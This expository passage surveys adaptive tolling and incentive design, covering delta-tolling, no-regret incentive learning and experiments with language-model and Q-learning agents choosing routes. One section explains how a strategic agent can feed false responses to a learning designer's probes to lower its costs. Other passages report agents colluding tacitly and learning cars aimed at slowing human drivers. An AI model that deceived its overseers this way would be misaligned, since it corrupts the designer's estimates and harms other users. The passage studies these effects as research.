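Their bound on excess traffic follows from the toll rule. Each change in a toll is γ times the excess, so the total excess over all rounds is at most the total rise in the toll divided by γ. In the corridors with γ = 5, the toll rises from 0 to 1, so the total excess is 0.2. On a road network, tolls cannot rise without limit because travellers would eventually stay at home. A larger γ therefore reduces the excess, but it also allows larger swings in the toll, which raise the bound on regret. If γ is 1/√T over T days, total excess and total regret both grow no faster than √T. When the period increases from 100 days to 10,000, the total bound becomes ten times as high, so the bound per day falls to a tenth. Jalota and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee slower growth in regret.

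In tests on a model of Sioux Falls with travellers who valued their time at about $5 to $100 an hour, the rule did better than fixed tolls based on average values of time, and better than moving each toll up or down by 10 cents a day.

This measure of excess lets a quiet day make up for an overloaded one. That is reasonable for roads, where, as Jalota and colleagues note, slightly exceeding capacity is acceptable, but it can be useless for robots. When the building's owner bears the cost of collisions and wants one robot in the short corridor, both robots take it at tolls below 1 and both take the long one at tolls above 1. If the toll starts at 0 and changes by 0.4 for each robot too many or too few, it rises to 1.2 and then alternates between 0.8 and 1.2 forever. In the long run, the short corridor holds one robot on average, as the owner wanted, but the robots collide in every round.

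### Delta-tolling

Delta-tolling sets each toll from the delay on the link. Sharon, Hanna and colleagues (2017), in *Real-time Adaptive Tolling Scheme for Optimized Social Welfare in Traffic Networks*, use the formula

toll = β × (current travel time − travel time on the empty link).

The short corridor's cost is currently 2 + 5x and would be 2 if it were empty, so with β = 1 its toll is 5x. The long corridor's toll is 5(1 − x). The carts then compare 2 + 10x with 3 + 10(1 − x) and settle at x = 0.55, the split with the lowest total cost. The operator can set these tolls without knowing how quickly either corridor slows down.

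These tolls are the marginal-cost tolls. If the delay on a link with traffic v is a · v^β, one more vehicle adds aβ · v^(β−1) to every other vehicle's delay. Multiplying by v gives the total added delay, which is β times the current delay. The designer therefore needs to know only the power β, provided it is the same on every link. A common formula for roads uses β = 4.

If drivers plan with the last round's information, tolls can make traffic swing between roads. On Pigou's two roads, everyone takes the narrow road if it was empty in the last round. Its travel time and toll both rise to 1, so in the next round everyone takes the wide road. Sharon and colleagues reduce these swings by moving each toll only a fraction R of the way to its newly calculated value. A small R also prevents the toll from jumping whenever a traffic light turns red, but it makes the toll slower to respond to real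 changes. An R of about 0.0001 worked best in their detailed simulations.

In those simulations, average travel time fell by 19% in Sioux Falls, from 24.7 to 19.9 minutes, and by 24% in downtown Austin, from 20.7 to 15.6 minutes. The paper gives these reductions as 24% and 32%, apparently because it divides by the new travel time instead of the old one. In a simpler model, where queues cannot back up and block other roads, the reductions were below 4% in Sioux Falls and below 1% in Austin, so most of the benefit in the detailed simulations probably came from preventing such blockages. The simulated drivers knew every toll and could change their route at each intersection, which is more realistic for connected vehicles than for human drivers.

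A longer study, *Network-wide Adaptive Tolling for Connected and Automated vehicles* (Sharon, Levin and colleagues, 2017), reported significant benefits in three kinds of traffic model, including one in which automated vehicles reserve their passage through intersections. *Link-based Parameterized Micro-tolling Scheme for Optimal Traffic Management* (Mirzaei, Sharon and colleagues, 2018) then introduced a version with separate parameters for each link.

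Moure's undated post *Delta Tolling for Improved Route Planning* adapts the idea to warehouse robots on a grid but reports no tests. Each cell is either free, with a travel time of 1, or blocked, with a travel time of 0. These values are presumably reversed, since they would make the toll on a blocked cell negative. Even with that corrected, delay is a poor guide to danger, because two robots that miss each other by a centimetre cause no delay and the toll there stays at zero.

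### Estimating the agents' costs

In adaptive incentive design, the designer estimates the agents' costs from their responses and uses the estimates to set the next incentives. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design*, state the problem as follows. Each agent chooses an action x, a number within some range, and has a private cost that may also depend on the other agents' actions. The designer wants each agent to choose a target action x* and to make a payment u there. The task is to find payment rules that make the targets a Nash equilibrium. If the agents' costs meet a condition that guarantees a single equilibrium, a straight-line rule is enough:

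payment = u + p · (x − x*),

where p is the slope of the agent's own cost at the target, with the sign reversed.

For example, a contractor chooses the share x of its trips that go through the short corridor. Its private cost is 5(x − 0.8)², so it prefers a share of 0.8. The operator wants a share of 0.5 and wants the toll to be zero there. The slope of the private cost at 0.5 is 10(0.5 − 0.8) = −3, so the operator sets a toll of 3(x − 0.5). The contractor's total cost is then lowest at 0.5, where it pays no toll.

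The operator doesn't know this cost but may assume that its slope changes linearly with x. For each rate p, the contractor chooses the x at which the slope equals −p. It chooses 0.8 when p is 0 and 0.6 when p is 2, so the slope is 0 at 0.8 and −2 at 0.6. The line through these points gives a slope of −3 at 0.5, so the right rate is 3. If the observations are noisy, the operator needs more of them and fits the line by least squares.

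The operator has to vary the rate, because repeating one rate reveals only one point on the line. In the algorithm by Vasileiou and colleagues, the operator draws a random rate whenever the information collected falls below a threshold that rises over time, and otherwise uses the current estimate. The number of random draws after t rounds is proportional to √t · log t. If the constant were 1, random draws would make up about 9% of the first 10,000 rounds and 1.4% of the first million. The operator ignores any response at the limit of an agent's range, such as a contractor that stops using the short corridor altogether, because the agent might have gone further if it could.

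*Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (2026), an earlier paper by the same researchers, covers only agents that do not affect one another and proves that regret grows no faster than t^(2/3) · log t. The later paper lets agents affect one another and lowers the bound to √t · log t. Both papers define regret as the sum of squared errors over the rounds, which gives small errors little weight. By itself, the later bound only guarantees that the ordinary sum of extra costs grows no faster than about t^(3/4). This still means that the average extra cost per round falls to zero, but the guaranteed rate is slower than if the √t · log t bound applied to the ordinary sum.

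The results depend on several assumptions:

- Agents respond to each incentive at once with an equilibrium. The later paper allows random errors in their responses, but the designer then has to issue each probe three times to avoid a biased estimate.
- The designer knows the general form of the costs. When Vasileiou and colleagues approximated cosine-shaped costs with polynomials, the incentives came close to the right values but never reached them.
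- The game has a single equilibrium. The original two-corridor game fails their condition, and they leave games with several equilibria to future work.

The bounds also describe only the long run. In the earlier paper's simulations, average regret barely fell when the random probes varied too little.

*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents whose actions change a shared environment, such as countries that pollute the same air. The designer knows how the environment responds but not what the agents prefer. The random probes shrink over time, and the average regret per round and the designer's average net surplus or deficit per round both approach zero.

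### Agents that are still learning

Real agents may need many rounds to reach an equilibrium, so waiting for them after every toll change is slow. *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads* (2021) proves that marginal-cost tolls can still lead a stream of traffic to the best outcome if tolls and traffic adjust together.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Equilibria via Incentives*, propose simultaneous design and play, in which the designer and the agents each take one step per round. The agents shift somewhat towards choices that currently look better. The designer estimates how a change in incentives would move the equilibrium, using the same kind of derivative as in the four-rover example but with the agents' current choices in place of the equilibrium. This estimate may be biased at first, but Liu and colleagues prove that the bias disappears and the incentives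 reach the optimum if the game has a unique equilibrium and the agents adjust fast enough compared with the designer. Convergence can fail if agents almost abandon an option early on, so Liu and colleagues modify the agents' learning rule to prevent this. The method also needs the derivatives of the agents' payoffs, so it deals with slow learning but not with unknown costs.

In *Coordinating the Crowd*, Mguni, Jennings and colleagues (2019) move the trial and error into a simulation. The simulated agents use reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that bring more reward. The designer then scores the result, changes the rewards and lets the agents learn again. The designer chooses each change by Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks promising rewards to try next. Mguni and colleagues applied this method to a logistics problem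 with 2,000 agents and to a traffic network. Mistakes in the simulation harm nobody, but the designer must know the agents' goals or have a good approximation of them, and real agents must settle into the same behavior as the simulated ones.

### Agents that mislead the designer

All these methods treat an agent's response as honest evidence about its costs. The contractor who prefers a share of 0.8 can profit from this by acting in every probe as if it preferred a share of 1. The operator then estimates a slope of −5 at the target and sets the rate at 5 instead of 3. In ordinary rounds, the contractor follows its true preference and chooses 0.3. Its own cost there is 1.25, but the operator pays it 1, so its net cost is 0.25 instead of the 0.45 it would have had by being honest.

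By lying, the contractor loses 0.2 in each probe and gains 0.2 in each ordinary round, so it gains overall once ordinary rounds outnumber probes. The algorithm by Vasileiou and colleagues is vulnerable to this lie because it makes probes rarer over time and does not update its estimates in ordinary rounds. A designer could compare ordinary responses with predictions, and a share of 0.3 instead of 0.5 would soon look suspicious. To avoid suspicion, the contractor would have to lie consistently, which would limit its gain.

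In other games, an agent can gain even by lying consistently. Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020) show in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* that when a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds, the follower can, in various settings, always compute a nearly optimal set of false payoffs to imitate. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2024) explains that a no-regret method does not protect the leader, because the leader learns what works best against the behaviour it sees, and a follower who knows the leader's rewards can choose that behaviour to suit itself.

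Agents have the most reason to deceive the designer when they expect to deal with it for a long time. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) notes that such agents will generally not volunteer information that the designer could use against them later. A single cart among many has no reason to lie because it cannot change the toll, but a contractor that owns a third of the carts can change it.

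Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, show that a leader can do better by learning, on average over possible followers, even if the follower is fully strategic. The leader could still lose by learning against a particular follower. *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026) instead has the leader announce its learning rule in advance, and models how a far-sighted follower would manipulate it.

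### When a wrong toll means a crash

A regret bound limits only the total loss, so it treats a few large losses like many small ones. A total that grows as √T over T trips is acceptable when wrong tolls cause delays, because the loss per trip soon becomes negligible. But when wrong tolls cause crashes, the same growth means that crashes may never stop, even though they become rarer.

Random probing is especially risky. Suppose again that the building's owner bears the cost of collisions and charges only robot B for the short corridor, which A always uses. B takes the long way round if its toll is above 1 and collides with A if it is below 1. In their main simulations, Vasileiou and colleagues drew probes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 10. If the owner chose B's toll this way, about 62% of the probes would be below 1 and cause a collision.

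Raising the toll gradually is also costly. An owner who starts at 0 and adds 0.2 after each collision has at least five collisions, each costing 10. An owner who starts at 5 has none. B never pays the toll, so lowering it to find the smallest one that works would save nothing and end in a collision. The high toll does harm only when A is absent, because B then spends an extra 1 to avoid an empty corridor.

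The owner therefore needs to know only an upper limit on what the short corridor could be worth to B, not B's exact cost. This works for tolls that nobody pays if all goes well, but it is less suitable for congestion tolls, because a toll that is far too high would empty a useful corridor. *Safe Pricing Mechanisms for Distributed Resource Allocation with Bandit Feedback* (2023) addresses the more general problem of pricing safely while users' responses are still unknown.

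If the operator has to learn the right toll from experience, it can find a starting value in simulation and then test it with robots that move slowly and have reliable brakes. A wrong toll then usually causes an emergency stop instead of a crash, and the operator can count stops as the road authority counts vehicles.

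## Do learning agents and language models choose routes as the theory says?

A designer who sets a toll predicts that agents will settle into an equilibrium, or close to one, once their costs change. Many route choosers are now programs that learn by trial and error, or language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to respond in ordinary words. In experiments, some of these agents settle where the theory predicts, some keep switching between routes, and some stay in an arrangement where almost any of them could do better by changing routes.

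### Fifty agents and two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 language-model agents choose between two identical roads every simulated morning. If n agents take a road, the trip takes

20 + 80 × n/50 minutes,

which is 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 if they all take the same road. *A Framework for Exploring Social Interactions in Multiagent Decision-Making for Two-Queue Systems* (2026) proves that when two options have identical costs, a split is a Nash equilibrium exactly when the two counts differ by at most one. With 50 agents, only 25 on each road meets this condition. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which every agent tosses a fair coin. It gives an average of 60.8 minutes, so a large group loses very little by leaving the choice to chance.

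Each agent was a separate copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Ezaki and colleagues gave it the rules, the roads it had taken and its travel times over the last five days, and a traffic message, and asked it to consider how other drivers might react. They compared four traffic messages, with ten runs of 60 rounds for each.

| Message | Average travel time | Typical share on the busier road |
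|---|---|---|
| No report | 96 minutes | 98% |
| Yesterday's travel time on each road | 71 minutes | 73% |
| A tip naming the road that is less crowded | 64 minutes | 63% |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it and congest that road | 95 minutes | 96% |

The first and last messages produced almost the same average in different ways. With no report, the agents switched roads together. One run started with 21 agents on one road and 29 on the other. All 29 on the slower road switched and most of the others stayed, which put 48 agents on the same road. From then on, nearly everyone changed roads every morning, like the two robots that keep leaving the same corridor at the same moment.

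With the warning, about 96% of the agents used one road, and only 7% changed roads from one day to the next. When Ezaki and colleagues continued the ten runs to round 100, every group stayed in this pattern.

This arrangement is stable, but it is not a Nash equilibrium. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, a trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. Any one of the 47 could switch alone and take 20 + 80 × 4/50 = 26.4 minutes, about 69 minutes less. Quantal response doesn't explain the arrangement either, because agents that misjudge travel times at random still choose the quicker road more than half the time, and these agents chose it about 4% of the time.

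Each agent probably avoided the recommended road because it expected the others to follow the tip. Since all of them did this, the road stayed empty, and the next morning's message recommended it again. In a sample of 2,750 explanations that the agents gave for their choices, 89% mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. Such explanations are weak evidence of how a model reaches its answer, but the agents' behaviour fits them. In matching runs with 20 agents, any agent that happened to take the empty road always went back to the crowded one the next day, even though its trip had been fast.

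When Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with the previous day's travel times, at least 96% of the agents immediately switched to the empty road, which then became the crowded one. The swings between roads shrank over the next few rounds, and the average travel time fell to between 67 and 74 minutes. Keeping the warning and adding the travel times to it helped much less, cutting the average from 95 to 86 minutes.

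Warning five agents in a group of 20 worked better than warning all or none. When the rest saw yesterday's travel times, the average travel time was 71 minutes with nobody warned, 65 with five warned, 80 with fifteen and 95 with all twenty. About 70% of agents that see the travel times choose the road that was quicker yesterday, compared with about 4% of those that see the warning. If 30% of the group sees the warning, about half the group chooses that road (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%).

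Ezaki and colleagues also simulated simple learners that, like the four rovers, follow a logit rule. Reporting yesterday's travel times made these learners swing between the roads much more, but made the GPT agents swing less. A designer who tested the report on the simple learners would therefore have rejected it, even though it helped the GPT agents.

### Other models and more reasoning

The warning had a similar but weaker effect on two other models. The share of agents that followed the tip fell from 26% to 13% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 24% to 13% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Average travel times rose by only about 3 and 5 minutes, respectively, and no group met the researchers' full definition of being stuck on one road.

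Reasoning improved results for GPT-5.4 mini but worsened them for GPT-6 Luna. When Ezaki and colleagues turned on reasoning in GPT-5.4 mini, the average with the warning fell from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75, and no group got stuck. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck in all ten runs, including the five with no warning. Its average with the bare tip was 92 minutes, although that tip had produced GPT-5.4 mini's best result. A message that works well with one model may therefore fail after an update.

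Asking the agents to consider other drivers' reactions may have encouraged them to second-guess one another. The game also had only two roads, which were identical. These limits make the exact figures a poor guide to other settings, but the experiment shows that language-model agents can ignore a large and repeated gain from switching roads.

### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in 12 groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter travel times. Travel times averaged 62.0 minutes in the groups that saw the previous day's travel times and 61.8 minutes in those that saw the tip and warning. If everyone in a group of this size chose a route by coin toss, the average would be 62.0 minutes, so people did about as well as the mixed equilibrium predicts.

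Some people usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it throughout the game, rather than choosing at random each time. These habits balanced out, and people chose the recommended road 51% of the time overall. The theory therefore predicted the total traffic well, even though it was poor at predicting individual drivers' choices. Differences between people may explain the balance, but the experiment did not test this by removing them.

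Another 240 people played in groups that included GPT-5.4 mini agents. All players saw the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents, but not how many.

| Agents in a group of 20 | People's average | Agents' average | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 15 | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

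The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and people increasingly took it. With 15 agents, people chose it 91% of the time. They probably learned to do this from their own trips, because their guesses about the share of agents were poor. They guessed 63% on average when the true share was 25%, and 69% when it was 75%.

People could balance the roads only while they made up at least half of the group. If 15 agents take one road and five people take the other, the agents' trips take 80 minutes and the people's take 40, and the people can do nothing more to help. An agent that switched roads would take 44 minutes. The group average of 71 minutes is much better than the 96 minutes of an all-agent group, but the agents' owners bear nearly all of the loss.

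### Copies of one program

Earlier calculations for robots that randomise assumed that they do so independently. Suppose two identical robots each take either corridor with probability one half, and the correlation between their choices is r. They then collide with probability

(1 + r)/2.

With no correlation this is 0.5. With a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.75, and two robots that always choose alike always collide.

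*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) makes the same point about the El Farol problem, in which people decide separately whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only if it isn't too full. If N agents each go independently with probability C/N, where C is the bar's capacity, they overload it at a predictable rate. But if they apply similar deterministic reasoning to the same history, they tend to go or stay away together. The paper concludes that unpredictability is a safety mechanism in such a system.

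*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested two copies of the same model and found that they tended to make the same choice. This raised their payoffs in games where both gain by matching and lowered them in games where they have to differ. Knowing that the other player is a copy doesn't help them differ, because it gives neither copy a reason to be the one that gives way.

The paper notes that its players had no number or outside signal that could break the tie, but giving each agent a number may not be enough. In the two-road experiment, the instructions told each agent its number, such as commuter 7 of 50. The agents could have split by odd and even numbers, but they still crowded onto one road. A robot designer who wants serial numbers to break ties should probably write the rule into the program instead of relying on a language model to produce it.

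### How the wording of the history changes the route

A language model has no memory of earlier rounds unless its instructions include them, so whoever writes the instructions must decide how to describe those rounds. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) tested eight descriptions with 18 GPT-4o agents over 40 rounds.

One of their games uses Braess's network, where selfish agents all take a shortcut that makes everyone's trip worse. Without the shortcut, here called the bridge, each of the two routes costs 210 plus 10 for every agent on it, so in equilibrium the 18 agents split evenly between the routes, at a cost of 300 each. With the bridge, all 18 cross it in equilibrium, at a cost of 360 each.

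The descriptions differed in three ways. An agent saw either the full transcript of the game or a short summary, and either its own past choices or everyone's. It also saw either its payoff in each round or its regret, which here means how much more it could have earned in that round by taking the best route. The table gives the average number of agents that crossed the bridge. In equilibrium, 18 cross.

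| Description of the past | Own choices only | Everyone's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript, payoffs | 8.25 | 4.74 |
| Full transcript, regret | 17.52 | 9.90 |
| Summary, payoffs | 15.90 | 10.88 |
| Summary, regret | 17.71 | 17.36 |

In an earlier experiment with the same costs, an average of 14.82 of the 18 human players crossed the bridge. Changing only the wording therefore moved GPT-4o from far below the human average to well above it.

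In the game without the bridge, every description gave an average of close to nine agents per route, but individual rounds were less balanced. With full transcripts, most agents crowded onto one route and then the other, and the emptier route typically held only about 15% of all agents. With summaries it held about 40%, compared with 50% in equilibrium. Goodyear and colleagues suggest that long transcripts make the model give too much weight to the latest round. Showing agents what everyone else did also made them switch more often.

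In the game with the bridge, summaries generally brought the agents closer to equilibrium and lowered their payoffs, because the agents do worse at equilibrium than with an even split. As before, a toll on the bridge would restore the even split. Here the toll must exceed 110, the amount one agent would save by switching to the bridge while the others stayed on their routes. But the toll works only on agents that compare costs correctly, and GPT-4o did that reliably only with some of the descriptions.

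### Learners that go round in circles

Q-learning is one of the simplest ways for a program to learn a route. The agent keeps an estimate of each route's cost and usually takes the route with the lowest estimate. After each trip it updates that estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (actual cost − old estimate).

The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, an agent that expected a cost of 2 and experienced 1.5 would next expect 1.75. The agent occasionally picks a route at random, in case conditions have changed.

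In *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning*, Carissimo, Nagler and Nax (2025) simulated 100 Q-learning agents in a version of Braess's network where everyone has a cost of 2 in equilibrium and 1.5 in the best arrangement. The agents often did not settle. Traffic would suddenly leave the shortcut and move towards an even split between the other two routes, then drift back over many rounds until nearly everyone was on the shortcut again.

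The cycles come from out-of-date estimates. An agent learns nothing about the routes it does not take, so one bad trip can make it avoid a route long after conditions there have improved. In these simulations, agents picked one of the three routes at random on 1% of trips, so an agent would test a given neglected route only about once in 300 trips. When Carissimo and colleagues let the agents update their estimates for all routes equally quickly, the cycles could disappear and the agents ended up in the inefficient equilibrium.

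The average cost over a cycle was below 2, so these learners did better than perfectly rational agents would have. Economists call this kind of behavior tacit collusion when companies' pricing programs keep prices high without any agreement. Here it benefited all the drivers, and it worked best when every agent had a learning rate of about 0.6 to 0.8.

But an owner can gain by choosing a different learning rate from everyone else. If the others use a rate of 0.6, an agent does best with a rate of about 0.01, and if the others learn slowly, it does best by learning fast. Carissimo and colleagues found no single setting that all owners would want to keep. When owners choose their settings selfishly, little or none of the gain over the equilibrium remains. The same incentive to differ could help on the two identical roads, where an owner whose agent behaved differently from the rest would have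 saved 69 minutes a day. Competition may therefore eventually reduce the herding, if owners notice the loss and can change their agents.

### Cars that learn among human drivers

Self-driving cars may learn their routes while sharing the road with people. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a traffic simulator with 22 vehicles and two routes. Vehicles on the shorter route have to give way to those on the longer one where the two meet. In one equilibrium, everyone takes the shorter route and the average trip takes 53.1 seconds. In the other, everyone takes the longer route and the average is 65.9 seconds.

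When a single self-driving car joined simulated human drivers who had already settled on their routes, every learning method tested found the best route. With ten learning cars, five of the seven methods never settled. The other two did, but they needed a large part of the 8,000 simulated days in a run (about 22 years of daily trips) to recover the better equilibrium. Problems began with just three to five learning cars. Each car tries to learn the travel time on each route, but the other cars change those times as they learn.

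The effect of failed learning on human drivers depended on which route everyone had used at the start. When it was the shorter route, human trips averaged 66 to 72 seconds with the five methods that failed, compared with 51 seconds with the more successful of the other two. When it was the longer route, human trips were slightly shorter if learning failed, at about 61 seconds instead of 62.5, while the self-driving cars took 78 to 84 seconds instead of 70. As in the mixed groups of people and GPT agents, the cars' poor choices left more room for everyone else.

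When the simulated people could also change routes, traffic moved from the better equilibrium to the worse one, even with the two methods that had settled before. This is a serious risk for a city, because the cars would have disrupted a working arrangement and no individual driver would have a reason to switch back. The evidence is limited, though, because the network is tiny and the human drivers follow a simple formula. Two of the five failed methods are also meant for cooperating teams, so we can infer little about self-interested cars from their failure.

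Learning went better in a larger simulation. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulated 1,200 drivers, each with three possible paths, on the street network of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. It replaced a third of the drivers with learning cars, whose aims ranged from minimizing everyone's delay to deliberately slowing down human drivers. The cars cut their travel times by up to 5%, and they were faster than the human drivers whenever their aim included their own travel time. Learning cars can therefore end up either better or worse off than other drivers.

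Some agents can also do better than others because they learn faster. Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026), in *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, simulated two groups of Q-learners that enter a Braess-type network from different places. With equal learning rates, the groups had similar travel times. When one group learned up to five times as fast as the other, it had shorter travel times after the shortcut opened, and the advantage lasted. Total travel time was about the same in both cases, so a designer who looked only at the total would have missed the inequality.

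In a simplified model of the Amsterdam metro, agents with equal learning rates reached the equilibrium, which is also the best arrangement. With unequal rates and a hypothetical new line, some runs never reached it. Michailidis and colleagues measure such losses with the price of learning, the total cost at a given moment divided by the lowest possible total. This measure is useful to a designer because, unlike the price of anarchy, it includes the period before agents settle. A new toll, like a new line, changes the best route, so slower learners may keep paying the toll after faster ones have found a way around it.

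### What this means for tolls

Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, tested how a language model responds to tolls. Travellers could take a free road, which took 45 minutes when empty, or a 30-minute road with a toll of HK$30. About 69% chose the toll road. When the researchers added a third road that was slower and more expensive than the toll road, at 37 minutes and HK$34, hardly anyone took it, but the share on the original toll road rose to 74%. When the free road took 40 minutes instead of 45, adding the third road raised the original toll road's share from 55% to 66%.

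A standard model, in which travellers exchange time for money at a fixed rate, predicts no change in either case. Marketing researchers call such a change the decoy effect, in which a clearly inferior option makes a similar but better one look attractive. For a designer, this means the effect of a toll may depend on the other tolls on the list. However, Sun and Li had told the language model to reason in an imperfect, human-like way, so a routing agent told to minimize cost might respond differently.

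The model also had limited influence on traffic. It only named the roads to use more, and a fixed rule then shifted traffic towards them by an amount that shrank every day. This rule probably explains much of the stability. When the model set each road's share of traffic itself, traffic on the free road and the toll road swung back and forth for the whole simulation.

Sun and Li used one agent to represent all travellers, so their test does not show how many separate copies of a model would respond to a toll. The two-road experiment with the warning suggests that the copies might all switch roads at once, or all fail to switch. This is an inference, because a toll is a certain charge, whereas the warning was a forecast about other drivers.

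Suppose the designer puts a toll worth 16 minutes on one of the two identical roads. In equilibrium, 20 agents take that road and 30 take the other, because travel time plus toll then comes to 68 minutes on both. The toll should therefore move five agents to the untolled road. But if all 50 agents reason alike and choose the same road, the toll moves either all of them or none. They might even stay on the tolled road if each expects the others to leave it.

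An adaptive toll would not fix this. If the whole crowd leaves a road when the toll rises above a certain level and returns when it falls below, the toll hovers around that level, as it did with two robots, and the crowd changes roads every round. Smaller corrections make the toll steadier, but the crowd still moves together. Real agents would probably respond less sharply. For instance, the GPT agents that saw yesterday's travel times split roughly 70 to 30 instead of all choosing the same road.

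As with the toll on robot B alone, the designer can avoid the problem by treating identical agents differently. It could pick 25 of the 50 at random, charge them the equivalent of 80 minutes for using the first road, and charge the other 25 the same for using the second. Travel times on the two roads can never differ by more than 80 minutes, so each agent's best road no longer depends on what the others do, and nobody pays if they all choose correctly. The closest evidence is that warning five of 20 agents worked better than warning all or none. The designer must be able to tell the agents apart and be allowed to charge them differently, but it does not need to know their costs.
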